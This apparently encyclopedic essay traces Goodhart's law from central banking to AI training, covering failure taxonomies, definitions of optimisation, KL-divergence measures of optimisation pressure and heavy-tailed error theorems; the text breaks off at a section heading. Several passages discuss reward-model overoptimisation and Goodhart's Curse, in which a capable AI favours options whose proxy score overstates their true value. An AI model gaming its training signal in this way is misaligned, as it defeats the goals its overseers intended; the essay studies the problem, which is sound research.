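# When Goodhart's Law Applies: Optimisation, Signals and Endorsement

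## What Goodhart's law says and what the question is

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure that tracks something people want tends to stop tracking it once they pursue the measure itself. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it forward in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. Social scientists have since applied it to school tests, crime figures and university audits, and artificial intelligence researchers apply it to systems trained to score well on some measure.

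Goodhart's own sentence is narrower than the law as people often quote it, as though every measure were bound to fail. Much of the argument about the law is over what a person or process has to do with a measure before it fails.

### The original wordings

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money (cash only, cash plus current accounts, and so on) that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry on his own adage, grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. He found it remarkable, though, that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures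 the banks had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart said that any statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The claim is about regularities that an authority uses to steer something. It doesn't imply that a regularity collapses merely because someone has observed it. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), citing Goodhart's 1984 book, gives a variant in which the regularity collapses whenever a government "seeks to rely on" it for control.

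Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relations estimated under the old policy mislead about the new one. Goodhart thinks his own version is a little more general because it also covers the authorities that set a target. The people under the target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it, but the authorities also want to claim success, and they may change their own conduct or ignore it when others manipulate the figures.

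Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was drawing on Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both versions drop Goodhart's "tend to", turning a tendency into a rule without exceptions. Both still require the measure to be used, since it has to become a target. But they leave open what counts as becoming a target, and most of the difficulty lies in that question.

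A third formulation, Campbell's law, may be older than Goodhart's. The American psychologist Donald Campbell presented a version of Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. According to the law, the more people use a social indicator for making decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The damage grows with use and affects both the indicator and the activity it measures.

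Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes comes close to a controlled comparison because it involves two counts of people in the same city. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. He explained that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He also noted that the census missed many young black men, which shows that a measure can be wrong even without pressure to distort it.

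### Goal, proxy and failure

Suppose a school authority wants the children in its fifty schools to read well. That is its *goal*, which is what it wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. Reading well is hard to observe directly, so the authority uses scores on a reading test as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A proxy is one kind of *specification*, which is any stated or coded version of the goal. Other specifications include a contract with a tutoring firm, an instruction to staff, and a reward function (the formula that assigns points to an AI system's behaviour during training).

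The authority in this example is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an *agent* acts. An agent can be, for example, a teacher, a firm or a computer program. Economists have long studied how agents fail to serve their principals. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an awkward special case called robust delegation, in which the principal builds an agent much more intelligent than itself. The principal decides which agent to build, which in one sense gives it all the power, but in another sense the agent holds the power because of its greater intelligence.

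A *Goodhart failure* happens when pressure on a proxy serves the goal less well than people expected from the proxy's earlier relation to the goal. "Pressure" means, roughly, anything that shifts outcomes towards higher scores on the proxy. The definition covers failures that differ greatly in seriousness, and much loose talk about the law comes from treating them as alike.

Some invented numbers help distinguish them. Suppose that in past years, children who scored ten points higher on the test were about twelve months ahead in reading. A school sets out to raise its scores.

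- It gains ten points, and reading improves by six months. The goal has gained less than the old relation gave reason to expect, but it has gained.
- It gains another ten points, and reading does not change. The extra effort has stopped helping.
- It gains ten more, and reading falls back by four months, because children now spend their library hour on practice papers. More pressure is making things worse.

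At the end the school is thirty points up and its children read two months better than when it began, where the old relation suggested thirty-six. So even the last step, the harmful one, has not taken the school below its starting point. "It backfired" can mean that the final push did harm, or that the whole effort did, and the second claim needs more evidence than the first. (Writers who call a failure "weak" or "strong" mean, roughly, the second and third items on the list; the exact definitions come with the mathematics of noisy measures.)

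### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the most widely used classification of how these failures arise. In its basic model, a "regulator", meaning whoever is trying to steer, cares about the goal value *G(s)* of each possible state of affairs *s* but can act only on a metric *M(s)*. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold *c* and allows only states where *M(s)* is at least *c*, as when an authority keeps open only those schools with an average score above 60. This can go wrong in four ways, and several often occur at once.

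*Regressional* failure occurs because choosing a high score also means choosing the luck or error that helped raise it. The top-rated restaurant in a large city is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky with its reviewers, so dinner there tends to be a little worse than the rating suggests. Goodhart's own evidence may include some of this effect. Each central bank picked the quantity of money with the steadiest record, and the best of several records usually owes something to chance. The chosen quantity would have tended to lose more of its steadiness than the others even if no bank had put pressure on it.

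*Extremal* failure occurs when a very high score arises in conditions unlike those in which people learned what the score meant. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so the usual relation between its readings and storm damage no longer holds at the top of the scale.

*Causal* failure occurs when the regulator's own intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. For example, someone who builds many windmills in a valley because it is windy slows the wind there. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any ignorance or error in the original figures, which were correct for a valley without windmills.

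*Adversarial* failure occurs when another agent with its own goals acts on the proxy. In the standard example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the money, and there ended up being more cobras than before. The story may not be true, but the name "cobra effect" is still used.

These four mechanisms are quite different, and not everyone accepts that they belong together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum reply to an earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional kind does not feel like something the original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it is very broad. The objection has some merit, because nobody in the restaurant example games anything, and the reviewers would have written the same reviews if the diner had stayed at home. Whether each mechanism needs an optimiser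 is a separate question, and it can't be settled from the four names.

Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition, by contrast, includes optimisation. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation "causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimiser's intended goal and its proxy. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, likewise gives as the standard definition one in which the proxy becomes "the target of optimization pressure". Under either definition, Goodhart's law requires optimisation, but only because of how the term is defined. The substantive question is whether the same damage also occurs, for the same reasons, when no person or process is optimising.

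Manheim and Garrabrant's definition also concerns the relation between proxy and goal, and does not directly cover whether the goal suffers. In one of their examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill. Scores on two different tests then become less closely correlated, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse than before. This is a Goodhart effect by their definition. It becomes a Goodhart failure only if somebody was relying on the old relation and got less of what they wanted.

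### One test, four uses

The reading test is a convenient example because the authority can use the same scores in quite different ways.

(a) It files them. The scores go into a cabinet and nobody consults them.

(b) It uses them to choose. The authority has money to expand one of its fifty schools and picks the one with the highest average. No teacher knew in advance that it would.

(c) It uses them to set pay. Teachers earn more when their pupils' scores go up, and they know it.

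(d) It uses them to train a tutoring program. Engineers let the program teach, look at the pupils' scores, adjust the program in whatever way seems to raise the scores, and repeat this many thousands of times.

Campbell's remarks on school tests fit the two ends of this range well. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", which describes the classrooms whose scores go into the cabinet. He also thought tests lose their value and distort teaching when scores become its goal, which is the danger once pay depends on them.

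The other two uses are harder to classify. When the authority picks a school to expand, it acts on the scores for a purpose, as Goodhart's central bankers did, but teaching goes on as before and no one has a reason to cheat. Training the tutoring program consistently favours whatever raises the score, but it does not follow that the program itself wants high scores or has any notion of what a score is. The score is plainly a "target" in Strathern's sense for the engineers, but whether it is one for the program depends on what the training has produced.

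Three questions follow from these cases. One is whether optimisation is *necessary* for the failure. Suppose the town's children gradually move to reading on screens while the test stays on paper, so that the scores become a worse measure of reading ability each year, even though nobody has tried to raise the scores. This might be the same failure happening more slowly, or it might just be a measure going out of date, and it would be good to have a reason for choosing between the two.

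Another question is whether optimisation is *sufficient*. Of fifty schools, the one with the highest score is quite likely better than most, even if it is not as good as its score suggests. Some tests may be so good, or the pressure so light, that pursuing the score does little or no harm to the goal. If so, Strathern's version is false because it allows no exceptions, and it would be useful to know which features of the test and the pressure determine whether pursuing the score harms the goal.

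The last question is whether it matters that the principal would accept the specification as their own goal. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which schools hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been defined as improving scores on that one test, and that they had done so. Most people thought it scandalous. But the contractors had met the specification as written, so the charge against them holds only if the schools wanted something it left out, and would have said so if asked whether the test score was all they wanted.

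## What counts as an optimising process

Whether Goodhart failures need optimisation depends on what counts as optimisation. Many failures happen without it if the term covers only a mind looking for the highest score, but far fewer do if it also covers any process that keeps high scorers and drops the rest.

### From a searching agent to a sieve

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, quotes a narrow definition from work on learned optimisers. Under this definition, a system counts as an optimiser only if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. A teacher who thinks up ten ways to raise test scores and adopts the most promising one fits this definition well.

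A planner that picks the best option from a list also counts as an optimising process, but a simpler one. For example, a route-finding program compares the possible routes, returns the quickest and stops. It does nothing to make the driver follow the route.

In a training procedure, such as the tutoring program's, the search happens outside the thing it shapes. According to Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, training selects a pattern of thinking in an AI system to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes the pattern to be selected.

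Natural selection works without engineers or anyone computing an animal's fitness, because animals that leave more offspring pass on more of their traits. The broadest category is the plain filter, which lets some things through and stops others. Demski treats the filter as the most basic form of selection, and natural selection as the much more powerful result of repeating it.

The threshold in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model is a filter of this sort. They say that the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart effect require "selection pressure" but no intervention by the regulator. So a filter is enough to produce half of the kinds they list, even though their definition of a Goodhart effect sounds as if it requires an optimiser.

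### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by where a whole physical system tends to end up, setting aside who is doing the optimising. An *optimising system* moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so even if it is disturbed on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team building a house is similar, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back in the morning.

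An optimising process does not need a mind. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as one, and so does a tree, which can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Flint argues that no separate part of the tree does the optimising, and that people expect to find a central intention only because they imagine their own minds that way.

Some systems fail his test. If someone moves one billiard ball while the others are in motion, the balls come to rest in different positions. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped.

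Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the valley stops the ball from rolling to the bottom, but a robot with the task of getting it there could lift it over. The system with the robot is more robust to barriers, though a small fault in the robot's memory can disable it. The system also has what Flint calls *retargetability*, because a small change to the robot's memory can give it a new destination for the ball, while no comparably small change to the valley would redirect the ball.

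His definition describes where a system goes and doesn't include a measure. To connect it with Goodhart's law, we have to add that the target configurations are those that score high on some proxy.

### Selection and control

Demski complains that people use "optimiser" for two different things. One is *selection*, in which a process can try any of the options, get feedback on each one and output a single choice at the end. Trying a bad option wastes time but does no other harm.

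In *control*, a process gets only one run. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensor readings. It cannot fly several paths and keep the best. Each turn affects both the outcome and which turns the missile can still make. A thermostat is a simpler controller, and a plant is like a very complicated thermostat.

The difference between selection and control matters when measuring how much optimisation has happened. For selection, one can compare the chosen option with a random one from the same pool. Measuring control requires deciding what would have happened without the controller, and it is much less clear how to do that.

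Demski tries several ways of precisely distinguishing selection from control and finds problems with each. Perfect feedback can't be the defining feature of selection, because many search procedures work with noisy feedback. Defining selection as a process in which only the end result counts also fails, because natural selection is clearly selection but has no final output for which earlier generations were only trials. Many systems also combine the two. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, and does so by searching through many possible moves, which is selection. Demski suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a process more than two kinds of process, and admits to being "still somewhat confused".

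### The four uses of the reading test

When the authority files the scores and nobody consults them, the scores are not used for selection or control. The teachers may still form an optimising system in Flint's sense, since they work towards children reading well and adjust when a child falls behind. But changing the filed scores would not affect anything in the classrooms.

Picking one school out of fifty to expand is selection done in a single pass. It fits Flint's definition less well, because he defines a process that unfolds over time and recovers from disturbances. The authority would still find the top school if someone shuffled the files. But if it discovers a marking error after building has started, it may well keep funding the same school.

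Paying teachers by results turns them into controllers. Each teacher has one class for one year, watches the practice scores and adjusts their teaching. The process is also robust in Flint's sense, since teachers who want the bonus will find another brand of practice paper if the school bans one. It is highly retargetable too, because a one-line memo tying pay to attendance would redirect the whole effort.

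Training the tutoring program is selection repeated thousands of times. As in the square-root example, if someone scrambles a few of the program's settings halfway through, further training will probably repair the damage. The finished program may be a controller when it teaches, responding to each child's mistakes, even if the score appears nowhere inside it.

The two accounts agree about the cabinet, the pay scheme and the training, but they differ on the single choice. Demski counts it as a weak example of a central kind of optimisation, whereas it barely fits Flint's account of an optimising process.

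### How much pressure

Every measure of optimisation pressure needs a baseline, an account of what would have happened without the process. The easiest case is a cut-off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models pressure by considering only the top share α of options, ranked by the proxy, with α shrinking towards zero as pressure grows. A share is more informative than a raw score, because a cut-off of 60 might exclude nearly everybody on a hard test and nobody on an easy one.

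Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimisation in bits. If a fraction *p* of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred, the result is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each extra bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Picking the best of *n* equally likely options is worth log₂ *n* bits.

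Researchers who train language models usually work with a different quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Each outcome has a ratio, which is its probability after the optimisation divided by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the probabilities after the optimisation. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits.

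OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the KL divergence as its measure of "how much optimization we have done". For a cut-off that keeps a share α, it equals −ln α, so keeping the top thousandth costs ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. OpenAI then considers *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a question and the system returns whichever scores highest on the proxy. This is roughly like keeping the top 1/*n* of answers, so one might guess a divergence of ln *n*. The exact figure is a little lower:

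KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To derive the formula, suppose each answer has a rank *u* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with ordinary answers spread evenly across that range. The best of *n* answers ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The density of its rank is therefore *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Since the density before selection was 1, this is also the ratio of the density after selection to the density before. The logarithm of the ratio is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. Among best-of-*n* answers, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the logarithm of the ratio averages ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

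For *n* = 1000, log₂ *n* is about 10 bits. The KL divergence is 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, which is 8.5 bits. The figures differ because 10 bits correspond to a result in the top thousandth, and the best of 1000 random answers misses the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

| *n* | log₂ *n* (bits) | ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* (nats) | The same divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
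| 50 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

The pressure from best-of-*n* grows slowly with *n*. OpenAI reports reaching about 10 nats with reinforcement learning (training by reward) before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 answers to each question to reach the same level.

For several years papers gave the formula as an exact result for language models in general. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula gives 5.9 nats at *n* = 1000 and keeps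 rising as *n* grows. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice. For *n* = 1000, their condition for this is that every answer has a probability far below one in a million.

The authority chooses the top school from all fifty, so that school's chance of being chosen rises from 1 in 50 to certainty, and the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The table's figure of 2.9 nats would apply to the best of fifty schools drawn at random from a very large pool.

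Researchers still use KL divergence in this way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as one budget and the amount of human preference data as another. But the same KL divergence can have different effects under different optimisation methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* that the formula relating KL divergence to the true objective was different for reinforcement learning than for best-of-*n*.

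The KL divergence also has no direction, so it would be positive even for a process that made the lowest-scoring answers more common. Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) measures direction locally, by comparing the direction that would raise the proxy fastest with the direction that would raise the goal fastest at each step of training. The result is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they are more than a right angle apart. Fronsdal calls a version of this "optimization pressure", but it mostly measures how well the effort is aimed rather than how much effort there has been.

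The choice of baseline remains the weak point. *How to measure optimisation power* objects to describing a one-in-a-million result by the number of "random tries" it would take, because it isn't clear what a random try is. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Language models have an obvious default, the model before optimisation, but people could reasonably disagree about what would have happened in a school system without the test.

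### Four awkward cases

Suppose the authority has only three schools to choose from, with average scores of 50, 60 and 70, and it picks the top one. Compared with a random pick, this applies optimisation pressure of ln 3, or 1.1 nats (1.6 bits). That pressure is small and applied only once, and under Flint's account the choice hardly qualifies as optimisation. But if the scores had been reversed, a different school would have got the money, so the scores seem to have influenced the outcome even though there were only three.

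Now suppose the authority chooses by lottery and happens to draw the school with 70. Yudkowsky's formula gives this single result the same 1.6 bits as the deliberate choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests averaging over everything an action might lead to, but the three schools would score 1.6, 0.6 and 0 bits, so a fair draw would still average 0.7 bits. The KL divergence of a fair draw from a fair draw is zero, which seems the right answer.

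Yudkowsky uses bits to measure how surprising a result would be if no optimiser were present, and a lucky draw is a little surprising. A worse problem is that somebody could choose the measure after seeing the result. *Defining optimization* notes that, whatever happens, one can claim the system was optimising for exactly that outcome. Yudkowsky considers this problem for a string of thirty coin flips that a mind supposedly wanted, and answers that the claim is justified only if it helps predict what comes next, which it never does for a lottery.

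A weighted lottery exerts small but real optimisation pressure. If each school gets one ticket per mark, the school with 70 marks has a 39% chance of being chosen, instead of 33% in an equal lottery. The divergence is only about 0.009 nats, but Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly allow for selection that works by shifting probabilities.

A population can drift without selection. For example, an island might have fifty beetles, half spotted and half plain, with the spots making no difference to survival. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on evolution, models each generation as a random sample based on the one before. In this example, chance alone would typically move the spotted share by about seven percentage points in a generation, and eventually one type disappears.

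The spots have no effect on which type of beetle takes over the island. Across a thousand such islands, the spotted beetles would take over on about half. Someone who visited later and found only spotted beetles might still suspect selection. Taken literally, Flint's definition even makes the island an optimising system, because its population moves from almost any mixture towards a state in which all the beetles are alike, and does so again if someone brings in a few of the missing type. But this process only pushes the population towards uniformity, with no pressure towards spots in particular.

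Real populations can lie between drift and selection. According to the same post, the effect of an advantage *s* stands out from the noise only if *s* times the population size is at least about 1. A 1% advantage is lost in the noise among 50 beetles, where the product is 0.5, but matters a good deal among 5,000, where it is 50.

A market can count as an optimising process even when no firm intends the result. Economists usually assume that firms optimise. Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* describes each firm as pursuing its own measure of economic satisfaction, often in conflict with the others. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds a second level, at which bankruptcy acts as a slow outer test of the faster methods firms use to make decisions.

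The outer test can put pressure on profit by filtering firms, even if the firms themselves do no optimising. Twenty bakeries in a town might choose their recipes at random and never change them. Those that lost money would close, and newcomers would copy the ones still open. After some years the town's bread would be cheap to make, although no baker had aimed at that. If the council started to subsidise rye, different recipes would survive.

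The market doesn't necessarily optimise everything it brings about. The surviving bakeries might also wake the street at four in the morning. If noise doesn't affect profit, a quieter bakery would have been no more likely to survive, so the market selected neither for nor against noise.

### Dependence on the measure

We can sort these cases by asking whether different outcomes would have become more likely if the measure had ranked the options differently. This works better than looking for a mind. The answer is yes for the three schools, the weighted lottery and the bakeries' profits, and no for the fair lottery and the beetles' spots. Intention does not affect the answer, and nobody needs to write the measure down. Natural selection, for example, works on the number of offspring, which no one records.

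Optimisation pressure on a score requires more than high scores becoming more common. Suppose a town introduces free school breakfasts, the children concentrate better and reading scores go up. The breakfasts would have helped the children just as much however the test was marked, so there is no pressure on the test score yet. The pressure begins when the council decides to keep the breakfasts because the scores went up.

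## Choosing by a noisy measure

Picking the top scorer from a list is one of the simplest forms of optimisation. As with the top-rated restaurant, the winner usually turns out worse than its score. How much worse depends on the kind of errors in the score.

Each option's score has two parts:

*M* = *G* + *E*

An option has a goal value *G* and a proxy score *M*, and its *error* *E* is *M* − *G*. Writing the score as *G* + *E* assumes nothing, but any claim about how often large errors occur, or whether an option's error is related to its goal value, is an assumption.

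### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's Curse

Suppose an authority estimates how many points each of ten equally good tutoring firms would add to its pupils' reading scores. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical error) of 5 points. If the authority hires the firm with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 7.7 points too high on average, even though none of the estimates was biased before the authority chose.

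Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that decision analysts did not understand it well. People who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed.

Disappointment doesn't make the choice a bad one. The authority lost nothing by hiring the firm it did, because all ten were equally good. When the alternatives differ a lot, the best one is more likely to be chosen. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaces some faulty simulation results from the original paper, still finds that the expected disappointment shrinks as the gap between the alternatives' true values grows.

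The curse does more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12, and at least one of the bad actions will have a higher estimate roughly nine times in ten.

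Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker starts from a prior belief about how good such options tend to be and adjusts each estimate towards it, adjusting noisier estimates more. In the example, the decision maker might know that actions of this sort average −$5 with a standard deviation of $15. The best-looking bad action typically has an estimate of about $96, which falls to about −$3 after the adjustment. The good action's estimate of $12 hardly changes, so the decision maker chooses the good action.

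*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tests this kind of correction on 10,000 simulated experiments. Among those whose estimated effect passed the usual 5% significance threshold, the uncorrected estimates were too high on average. The Bayesian estimates were not, but they used exactly the right prior, which the simulation supplied. Arbital points out that a search over a very wide range of options will also tend to find the ones for which the prior or the assumed noise is wrong.

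Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. He imagines a powerful AI system choosing whichever option scores highest on a proxy for human values. An option with a very high score is unusually likely to be one whose true value the proxy overstates, so the system tends to choose such options without looking for them.

Unlike in the case of the tutoring firms, the error here is in the definition of the system's goal, so learning more about the options does not remove it. A more capable system also searches more options, so it finds ones with larger errors. If this is right, a flaw that was harmless in a weak system could do a great deal of harm in a strong one.

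The article concedes, however, that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". It also gives an apparent counterexample, which it credits to Garrabrant. If the goal and the score follow bell curves and are positively correlated, choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high goal value.

### Ordinary errors and rare large ones

In Garrabrant's example, suppose *G* and *E* each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and are *independent*, meaning that knowing an option's goal value gives no information about its error. The score *M* then has variance 2, and the best of 100 options has an expected score of 3.55. Since *G* and *E* contribute equally to high scores, its expected goal value is half that, about 1.77.

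Now suppose *G* is the same as before, but the score is perfect for 999 options in every 1000 and the remaining one has an error between 100 and 1000, with every value equally likely. Any option with an error then scores higher than every option without one.

| Options searched | Bell-curve errors: winner's expected *M* | Bell-curve errors: winner's expected *G* | Rare large errors: chance that the winner is an error | Rare large errors: winner's expected *G* |
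|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | near 0 |

With bell-curve errors, the goal value keeps rising with the score but falls further short of it. Whether this counts as a Goodhart failure depends on what people expected. *G* averages half of *M* at every score, in the middle of the range as well as at the top. Someone who had compared the two in ordinary cases would predict a goal value of 1.77 for a winner scoring 3.55, and would be right on average. Only someone who expected the goal value to equal the score would get less than they expected. This supports the complaint that regressional failure doesn't belong with the other kinds, because here the statistical relation has not collapsed.

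When errors are rare but large, the winner's average goal value rises at first, peaks at about 2.3 when the search covers around 130 options, and then falls. At 10,000 options the winner is no better on average than an option picked at random. The score would also have looked excellent in testing. A check of 100 random options would have a 90% chance of finding no errors, and searches of up to a few hundred options find better winners with this score than with the bell-curve one.

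The second example only illustrates what can happen, and its result doesn't hold for an unlimited search. No error can exceed 1000, so a big enough search finds many options with errors close to the maximum, and the choice among those depends on *G* again. With ten million options, the winner's expected *G* is back up to about 1.7. What happens in general depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

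### What the tail theorems say

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Formally, e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity for every positive *t*. A bell curve is light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of its values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. Under a *power law* in which the chance of exceeding *x* falls as 1/*x*³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

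*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two contrasting results about what happens when only options scoring at least *t* are selected and *t* keeps rising. Both assume that *G* and *E* are independent.

- If *E* is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense called "subexponential") and the tail of *G* is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal of the options that get through returns to the plain average of *G*. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.
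- If the tail of *E* is lighter than every exponential, as a bell curve's is, and *G* has no upper limit, the expected goal of the options that get through grows without limit.

Comparing an option with *G* = 1 to one with *G* = 0 shows why. To pass a cut-off of 10, the first needs an error of at least 9 and the second needs at least 10. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to pass.

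| Cut-off | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error (1/*x*³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Raising the cut-off makes goal value matter more if the errors follow a bell curve. If they follow a power law, the better option's advantage shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, until nearly every option that passes does so because of a huge error, whatever its goal value.

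"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this result, since the goal only falls back to where it would have been without selection. If the errors are independent, a cut-off cannot leave it lower than that. An option's chance of passing never falls as its goal value rises, so the options that pass must be at least as good on average as the pool they came from. For the school that raised its test scores, this means the last push can undo earlier gains, but the whole effort can't leave the school worse off than when it started.

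El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether *M* and *G* are still correlated among the top scorers. They call the law *weak* if the correlation there is close to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* if it is negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

In the simplest weak case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. If the error averages 0.1, choosing more selectively helps until only about the top 10% are left. Beyond that point, the expected goal stays at 0.90 however strict the selection is, and the correlation between the measure and the goal is exactly zero.

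With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative because of how large the errors are among the options that pass. Under the 1/*x*³ law, errors above 10 average 15 and errors above 9 average 13.5. At a cut-off of 10, the options with *G* = 0 that pass therefore have an average score of 15, which is higher than the 14.5 average for the better options with *G* = 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this case. If ρ is the overall correlation between *M* and *G*, it can be counter-productive to select more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of options. Even a correlation of 0.99 would justify selecting no more narrowly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule shows that a high correlation can hide this risk, but it assumes a goal with an upper limit and power-law errors, so most proxies may be safer than it implies. With bell-curve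 errors, they find that the correlation among the top scorers still goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are typically a quarter of the size of the variation in the goal, the correlation holds up until roughly the top 0.03%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if both *G* and *E* follow power laws and *G* has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, because an extreme score then nearly always results from an extreme goal value. The effect of a heavy-tailed error therefore also depends on the distribution of the goal.

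The meanings of "weak" and "strong" vary between sources. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies cases mainly by where the expected goal ends up as the cut-off rises towards the highest possible score.

| Outcome | Correlation of *M* and *G* among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
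| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Goes to its minimum |

The independent bell-curve example is benign because the maximum can be infinite. The power-law example is strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one, because the goal falls back to its average of 0.5 rather than approaching its minimum of 0.

### Errors that depend on the goal

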